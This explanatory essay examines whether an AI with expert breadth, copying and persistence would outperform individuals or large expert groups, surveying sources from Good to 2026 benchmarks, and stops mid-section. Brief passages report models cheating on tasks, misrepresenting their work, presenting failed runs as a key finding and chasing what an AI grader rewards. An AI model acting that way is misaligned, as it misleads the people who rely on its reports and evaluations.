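# Would an AI with every human skill, unlimited copies and no fixed lifespan be more capable than anyone before it?

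## What is being claimed, and what does the claim assume?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. It remains hypothetical, and some writers compare it with the cleverest single person, others with a large organisation of experts. Many writers on AI risk expect such a system. They argue, roughly, that a future AI would have expert skill in every field, whereas a person masters one or two. Its owners could run as many copies as their computers allowed and could restore it from a backup after any failure, so it would have no fixed lifespan. It would also improve quickly. They conclude that a system with all these properties would be more capable than any human who has ever lived.

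That claim is about what such a system could do. Arguments for catastrophe add a premise about aims, which is that capable agents would value power as a means to their other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats that idea separately, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of that idea do not establish what the case for catastrophe needs.

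### Models, weights, instances and compute

A model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. It has layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model.

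Training sets a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good outputs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

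An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working memory. Many instances can run at once from a single set of weights. What an instance learns during its task stays in its working memory unless someone uses it to train the weights further.

Compute is the computing power available to train or run models. It limits how large a training run can be and how many instances can work at once.

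### From Good to Hendrycks

The idea is much older than the technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists early statements of it, including Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

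Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but the standard is demanding because the machine has to beat every specialist at the specialist's own work. The intelligence explosion he describes requires only skill at designing machines, not breadth, copying or long life.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good expected the machine by 2000. He rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises so that readers could see what an opponent has to deny. He also graded the outcomes. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. These grades assume that very different systems can be compared on one scale, and Chalmers concedes that someone might reject the scale. Current systems have made this worry more concrete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their capabilities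 as "jagged", with excellent results on difficult tests but failures at some basic tasks, and such a profile has no obvious single position on a scale from mouse to genius.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considers properties that any mind running on a computer might have, rather than a single remarkable machine. Better hardware could let such a mind think faster or consider more things at once. It might revise its own algorithms and design new mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. Copies could share skills and goals, and might avoid biases that handicap human reasoning. Copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run the copy, whereas a child takes nine months to be born and then two or three decades to become productive.

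According to Sotala, copying depends on having enough hardware, and nearly all the non-hardware advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. Developments since 2012 have supported the first condition more than the second. Companies routinely run many copies of one model. But automatic optimisation produces the features inside a deep-learning model, so its learned skills do not come with a readable design that someone could edit.

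The same paper reports an objection Bach made in 2010. Bach argued that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would only give organisations more of what they already have. Sotala replied that organisations can add people but cannot make anyone think faster, that they lose efficiency as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them can hijack their goals. The reply has some force, but it rests on AI's better coordination and faster thought, and hardly at all on its expertise in many subjects, which universities also have.

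Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second. Human working memory holds four or five items. Brains, unlike chips, tire after a few hours and begin to decay after a few decades. Bostrom also described a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one common goal, and imagined a billion copies that synchronise their databases so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He noted that such exchange requires a standard format for memories, and that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers.

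Bostrom also divided superintelligence into three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is at its best on tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

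Each form suits different tasks at first, though any of them might eventually build the others. The guide gives an example of the difference. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner, unless they have a clever way to complement each other. Groups often do well because their members know different things and try different approaches, but identical copies start out without that variety.

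In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton observed that exactly the same digital model can run on different pieces of hardware, which makes it "immortal", whereas knowledge that depends on the quirks of one device is lost when that device stops working. Thousands of identical copies can each study a different dataset, and averaging the changes to their weights lets every copy benefit from what the others learned. Hinton gave this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This method pools what copies learn during training. It remains a separate question whether copies already at work could pool what they learn on the job, and whether they could do so as efficiently.

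Hendrycks (2023) makes the comparison most fully in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that AIs could read every book ever written on a subject, and that their capacity for both breadth and depth could let them "master all subjects at the level of a human expert". An AI could also "multiply itself perfectly without limit" to make backups or put more workers on a task. People can keep up perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AIs might maintain millions with one another. Because microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think in one second of human time.

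The figure of 11 days deserves the least trust because it treats the speed of a component as the speed of thought. A thought in a neural network takes an enormous number of component operations, as Bostrom's own remark about the brain's computing power implies. Hendrycks's conclusion that AIs will be more capable than humans on every dimension, often vastly so, also goes further than its support, most of which concerns what AIs *could* do. His precedent for a rapid overtaking is the board game Go, where programs struggled to compete with people and then quickly surpassed them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike medicine and diplomacy, so it is weak evidence of how fast AIs would overtake people in those fields.

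### Six advantages of digital intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a more recent report from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. This list stays closer to what computers demonstrably do.

The first advantage is input and output speed. A current language model can take in several books in seconds. More compute also speeds up internal processing, because extra hardware can run one line of reasoning faster or many side by side. An AI's working memory and ability to memorise can far exceed a person's, and existing systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.

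Substrate independence means the AI does not depend on any particular computer. An operator can move it to a faster or more economical machine, potentially while it is running. Lossless replication applies to both the program and its memory state, so operators can back up, restore or pause an AI, or start more copies as needed. The sixth advantage is high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Systems can train on each other's recorded experience, and systems of the same design can exchange the learning signal itself, for instance as averaged updates to their weights.

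All six grow with compute, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen. They also give some reasons for caution. Analogue hardware, which brains resemble, could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Watching a record of somebody else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. They also cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines with fast connections may not develop such models because they may never need them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, which weakens Lawrence's argument but does not refute it.

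The six advantages all multiply abilities the system already has. None of them is itself a skill, such as chemistry or sound legal judgement. A thousand copies of an AI that is mediocre at chemistry would be quick and tireless but still mediocre, and whether together they could match a good laboratory depends on the work. The list therefore gives good support to the parts of the argument about persistence and copying, some support to the part about growth, and very little to the idea that one system will become expert in everything.

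### One person or ten thousand

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes from confusing a weaker claim with a much stronger one. The weaker claim is that the system would be more capable than any individual human, while the stronger is that it would be more capable than large, well-organised groups of human experts. Good and Chalmers set their thresholds by comparison with individuals. Bach's objection shows why someone might want a higher threshold, since people rarely build aircraft or run vaccine trials alone.

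Genewein and colleagues adopt the higher standard. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts in almost all domains. They set the bar above the best human groups partly because a single AI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and this way they don't have to decide whether that counts as one mind or many.

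They set the bar at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. Such a group is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of skilled work. The system should also be at least ten times faster, doing in a year or less what the group does in ten.

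Fixing the tools available to humans at 2010 closes a loophole. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold defined by human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. They set this definition aside, partly because it might set a much higher threshold, since people who work with a powerful AI can keep contributing for a long time.

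Both thresholds have theoretical support from the Legg-Hutter score, which answers the doubt about whether intelligence has a scale at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the score in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle specify, giving simpler tasks more weight. This gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning, but no computer can calculate the score exactly, so in practice measurement has to rely on comparison with human beings.

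Genewein and colleagues place a system between AGI and ASI if it is expert in every field but no better than the experts in any. The popular version of the argument begins with such a system. It would have a wider range of expertise than anyone who has ever lived, but it would only equal a good topologist in topology, and it would have no specialism that a large university lacks.

### Six assumptions

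Getting from "expert in every field" to "more capable than anyone before it" requires at least six assumptions, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. One system reaches expert level in nearly every field. An uneven profile threatens this if the weak spots fall on skills that whole occupations depend on.
2. Holding the fields together yields more than separate specialists do. A hospital already employs a cardiologist and a pharmacologist, and the assumption is that one mind with both kinds of knowledge would see what their conversations miss.
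3. The system persists and keeps learning. A backup can preserve a model indefinitely without making it any wiser, so survival and learning need separate evidence.
4. Copies add useful work and can act together. A thousand copies that make the same mistake, or that spend their time waiting for one another, add little.
5. Ability keeps rising past the human level. Good's cycle of machines designing better machines is one way this might happen, and larger amounts of compute are another.
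6. Intellect turns into results. Genewein and colleagues point out that an experiment on a living organism or an economy runs in real time if nobody can simulate it precisely enough, and that building things takes energy and materials as well as time.

The weaker claim needs few of these assumptions. It rests mainly on expert breadth (1), because no person comes near to mastering every field. Intellect also has to turn into results (6), but only about as readily as it does for a capable person. If the comparison covers a career rather than an afternoon, the system must also keep learning (3), since people get better at their jobs. The weaker claim does not require copies or any special benefit from combining fields. It requires ability beyond the human level (5) only on Good's strict reading, where the machine has to surpass each specialist in that specialist's own subject.

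The stronger claim is harder to establish because a large organisation also covers many fields, outlives its members and learns. Expert breadth and persistence would therefore only make an AI its equal. To be more capable, the AI has to gain from combining fields in one mind (2), from copies that work together better than employees do (4), or from ability that keeps rising (5). These gains can partly substitute for one another. Very good coordination among a great many copies might be enough even if each copy were no better than an ordinary expert, and a large enough rise in ability might make up for having few copies. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the probability of the stronger claim by multiplying the probabilities of all six assumptions, because the claim doesn't require all of them to hold.

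Nothing can substitute for turning intellect into results (6), and the stronger claim requires much more of it than the weaker one does. If solving a problem takes ten years because patients in a trial have to age that long, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than the trial's organisers will still wait for most of that decade, unless it can find another way to learn the answer.

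## How close are today's AI systems to expert skill in every field?

Whether one system can be expert in nearly every field depends on what an expert has to be able to do. A tax lawyer knows the tax code, can answer a hard exam question about it, and can take on a client with a box of receipts and a vague worry and produce a return that will survive an audit. In people these abilities usually go together, which is why employers accept an exam result as evidence that someone can do the job. The best general-purpose AI models of late 2026 know something about almost every subject and solve set problems in many of them as well as specialists do, but they are much less reliable at doing the specialists' work.

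### Knowledge and set problems

Breadth of knowledge is the least disputed part of AI systems' skill, and specialists now consult general models on their own subjects. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding.

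Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a collection of 50 unpublished, research-level set problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write its own scripts but got no human hints, gave the right final answer to 98% of the problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Because the problems were unpublished, the model is unlikely to have remembered the answers. One model also covered the whole collection, although a physicist's expertise is weaker outside their own specialty.

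OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists similar results in other fields. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. However, ARC-AGI-3 results depend heavily on the software around the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

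For each of these problems, somebody had already decided the question was worth asking, stated it precisely and made sure it had an answer. Those tasks are a good part of the work in most jobs.

### Achievements in five fields, and how much help the models had

Models have also produced results that nobody had before. The amount of outside help varied a great deal.

In theoretical computer science, a general-purpose model came close to working alone. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving it needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal version of its model Claude found the core algorithm with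 no human input.

Genewein and colleagues include these refutations in a list of feats that still take a great deal of expensive computing. The list also includes OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Other mathematical results have come from a model inside a larger research system. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes one such system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and by its third day had proved a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008. Part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the system. A new Anthropic model took 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, but it had the help of a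 proof that mathematicians have had since the 1990s.

The cryptography example is closer to detective work. Widely used American standards rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Those looking for the numbers' origin had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how an internal model worked out, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. People had chosen the question, and one of them had offered a bounty for the answer. People directed more of the work in September 2026, when two engineers in turn broke the public record for factoring the kind of large number used in RSA encryption. Their coding agents, models that carry out long tasks on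 a computer, adapted existing open-source software to run on faster chips, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program helped greatly because it defined what the new one should do, and the engineer could compare the two.

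Protein design relied most on specialised tools. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a shape, and a drug designer often wants a shape that attaches to a particular target in the body. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised biology models helped supply the sequences of units and choose which candidates to make, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). Linford's *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins, about 11%, attached to their targets in the laboratory. Attachment is an early step towards a medicine, and the 11% rate is hard to judge without knowing how often a specialist with the usual tools would succeed on the same targets.

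In all five fields people could check the result fairly easily, with a proof checker, a comparison of two programs or a laboratory test. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, this matters because recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. In a field such as biology the feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore allow that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow domains long before they do so generally. Success in mathematics and code, like success at Go, is weak evidence about fields such as management, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good.

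### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested this more directly by trying to automate its own employees' jobs. In February 2026, *How close is AI to taking my job?* described the method, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The agents of that time failed every task.

A larger round followed in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

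Epoch graded the output by hand against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. The score is the share of those points that the output meets, and at 100% Epoch would be content to hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top-scoring models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

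A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks, because a task passes only if everything in it is good enough. If a rubric has 20 points and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. Real rubric points are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but other tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers a test built on office projects that run for weeks. Claude Fable 5, a model since replaced, met more of the criteria than any competitor but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

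AI systems can know a subject well and still fail to recognize when their work is bad enough to start again. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from. In November, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

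The absence of passes is limited evidence, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. In October it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks are therefore the ones that models can't yet do. They also come from one small organisation that studies AI, so they can't be expected to represent work in fields such as nursing administration or contract law.

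The rule of one attempt without help is also strict, since most employees get comments on their drafts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives an example of how much comments can change. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poems. Each fix took the model minutes, and Mollick thought the final website would have taken people months. But Fable relied on Mollick's taste to find every problem, and a system with expert skill in literature would have to find them itself.

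### How two models can tie on an index and differ at work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into one scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score, but the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A gets 90% on set problems and 50% on open-ended work, while model B gets 85% and 80%. If set problems get nine-tenths of the weight in an average, A scores 86 and B scores 84.5, which is nearly a tie. If open-ended work gets nine-tenths of the weight instead, A scores 54 and B scores 80.5. Epoch's index uses a more elaborate method than an average, but it too can only reflect the tests it includes. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade,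 and that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on the test.

Users' experience of GPT-6.2 Astra fits this explanation. Mowshowitz found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. An exam question removes most of that difficulty by spelling out what the examiner wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the release that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

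Which AI model ranks first depends on the kind of work, as one would expect if no model is yet good at all of it. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a benchmark that covers 11 valuable domains, including chip design, law, biology and finance. When the benchmark came out at the start of November, the best model scored just 12%. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. They had drawn up the 206 tasks with 14 specialised data partners to make them typical of each domain, so Astra's lead may reflect more than skill at tests. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first in simulated nine-hour workdays. It completed 69.6% of them, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and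 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

### The uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, October 2025) was an early attempt to measure this unevenness ability by ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Ten abilities are scored, each worth up to ten points.

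| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57% lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so full marks in mathematics offset a zero for storing memories. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. The lower figure is the better guide to assumption 1, because an accountant who forgets every client overnight can't compensate by being better at calculus. Even a score of 100% would only mean parity with a well-educated adult, which falls short of expertise.

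Developers have replaced both models several times since, and newer profiles tend to compare fields instead of mental abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but got 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. These are small differences between strong scores, but the gap is larger in games. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of those research problems in physics, yet it wins 17% of its runs at the hardest setting of the card-based video game *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart put top human players at about 85%.

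The weaknesses have also become harder to describe. Mollick argues that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts, and the examples from the Auden course were mostly lapses of taste and judgement. Chan and colleagues report cruder failures, saying that systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that models trying to invent an AI training technique achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-made one.

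Gaps in an AI's skills matter more when many jobs require the missing skills. Few people would care that an excellent engineer was poor at a card game. But nearly every occupation requires people to judge the quality of their own work and report on it honestly, so a model that does this poorly is held back in many fields.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds will always be uneven. In Kelly's view, intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, but neither ranks above humans overall. Kelly added that engineers cannot maximise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will not match specialised minds at their specialities.

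Kelly was right about the dimensions, as the table shows, but assumption 1 is compatible with that. A system can match expert chemists at chemistry and expert lawyers at law without the two skills sharing a common scale. And a system that beat every person on every dimension would be more capable than any of them, whichever dimensions one cared about.

The trade-offs are a more serious threat, but the record since 2017 mostly contradicts Kelly on this point. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores rose and none fell. GPT-6 Astra, a single general model, then came close to full marks in physics, mathematics and software exploitation. A household on a fixed income that spends more on food has less for rent, but if its income doubles, it can spend more on both. Developers have likewise kept increasing the compute and data that go into their models, and skills such as reading, reasoning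 and programming are useful in almost every field.

Models of the same date do show trade-offs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, led in mathematics but trailed in software. Trade-offs may also appear between versions. Mowshowitz had thought that models no longer had trouble understanding the user's wishes, but saw the problem return in GPT-6.2 Astra. The protein experiment also gives Kelly some support, since specialised models still did part of the job. A general model that can call on specialised tools doesn't need to contain every skill itself, though human experts can use the same tools, which narrows its lead. The trade-offs would defeat assumption 1 only if they kept some field below expert level however much compute developers added. There is no sign of such a limit in fields where results are easy to check. Progress in taste and judgement is harder to measure, and Kelly could still be right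 about those.

### When might one system cover every occupation?

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone close to expert skill in every field. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) said 2047. Anyone who doubts that assumption would expect a later date.

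The milestone is much stricter than the weaker claim requires, since no human being is in the top tenth of even a dozen professions. Because it covers every such occupation, one profession where AI lagged could delay it for decades after AI had overtaken people in the rest. The institute collected its answers in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The same people might well give earlier dates today.

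Anthropic's staff sound far more optimistic, but they answered a different question. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that 91% of the employees who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Such a discovery may require expert skill in only one or two fields, so AI could make one long before it outperforms good professionals in every field. The employees' views deserve to be taken seriously because they may know about models the public has not seen, but they also chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress and would profit from it. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, but their expectations for the next four years differed.

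## What could one mind with every specialism do that a team of specialists cannot?

Large universities already have experts in nearly every field, so an AI's breadth gives it an advantage over them only if one mind gains something from having all that expertise together (assumption 2). We have had little chance to test this in people, because nobody is an expert in more than a few fields.

### Why people specialise

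The standard economic explanation comes from Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, while knowledge keeps growing. Each generation of inventors therefore has more to learn before it can add anything new. An inventor can study longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

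Jones's model treats the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs as a circle, and each inventor learns an arc of it. The amount to learn is the breadth of the arc, *b*, times the depth of knowledge in the area, *D*, and the cost of an education rises with that amount. If *D* doubles and inventors spend no more on their education, they can learn only half as much of the circle. A team needs to know the whole circle to put an idea into practice, so the smallest possible team has 1/*b* members, rounded up. Inventors who each know a fifth of the circle, for example, need teams of at least five.

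In the model, colleagues can pool their knowledge to carry out an idea, but each idea comes to one inventor, and inventors with a wider education have ideas more often. Jones's reasons are that a wider range of facts and methods offers more combinations, and that broad inventors may be better at judging which of their ideas will work. This is an assumption of the model, and the data do not test it.

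Even if the assumption is right, whether one broad mind beats a team of five specialists depends on how steeply the flow of ideas rises with breadth, because the team has five people having ideas. If doubling an inventor's breadth doubles the flow, one mind that knows the whole circle has as many ideas as five specialists who know a fifth each. If doubling the breadth quadruples the flow, the single mind has five times as many ideas as the team. If it adds only 41%, the team has more than twice as many as the single mind.

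Patent data show that inventors have been specialising. Jones used 2.9 million American patents granted between 1963 and 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors through a public website. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, with increases in all 36 technological categories. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, Jones looked at how often solo inventors switched fields from one patent to the next, and concluded that specialisation increased by about 6% per decade.

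Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors and patents for amusement devices 1.41, yet inventors in almost every field made their first invention at about 29. In the model, this happens because people entering a field with more to know learn a smaller part of it rather than study for longer.

Other causes may have contributed to these trends. The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that new ideas are getting harder to find because there is more to learn, and suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting resources instead. Teams may also have grown partly because companies changed how they share credit. The more such causes explain the trends, the less an AI would gain by escaping the burden. But it would still escape the limit Jones starts from, because a model does its basic learning once, in training, and every copy starts with the result.

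### Links that no specialist sees

One mind with every specialism might notice when two fields each hold half of an answer. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such answers "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986, because every part is already in print. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up.

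Medical papers on Raynaud's syndrome described patients whose blood was unusually thick, whose platelets clumped easily and whose blood vessels tightened too readily. Papers on dietary fish oil, which had different readers, reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to tighten. Swanson reasoned that if both sets of papers were right, fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, an idea nobody had proposed before.

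Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a trial with 32 patients, and Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, counted its result as support. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), found that after six weeks on fish oil, patients could stand the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack began, up from 31.3 minutes at the start. Among patients with no underlying disease, the cold no longer set off an attack at one of the later visits in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, so it is modest evidence for the treatment, but it shows that a link found entirely by reading can hold up when tested.

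The other possible gain is that a single mind does not have to explain one field to specialists in another. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Jones quotes a historian of the invention who thought Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A mind with all three men's knowledge would not have needed to find Faggin or bring him up to date. Still, the three did build the microprocessor, so specialisation slowed the invention but did not prevent it.

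### Most combinations lead nowhere

The number of possible links between fields grows much faster than the number of fields. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A mind expert in all of them could in principle look for discoveries in every combination, while someone who knows two fields well covers only one pair.

Nearly all of these groups will yield nothing useful. Suppose that one in every thousand groups of three contains a useful discovery, or about 162 in all. Suppose also that the AI recognises every one of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest as promising. It will then produce about 8,240 leads, of which only one in 51 is real. If each lead needed a trial as large as the fish-oil one, testing them all would take more than 260,000 patients. If the AI wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, it would produce about 320 leads, half of them real.

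Breadth therefore helps only if there is an easy way to tell good combinations from bad ones. Mathematics has one, because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. In medicine, someone has to use good judgement to rule out most of the bad leads before anyone recruits a patient, and judgement is one of the things current models are worse at (see section 2).

### Unusual combinations in published science

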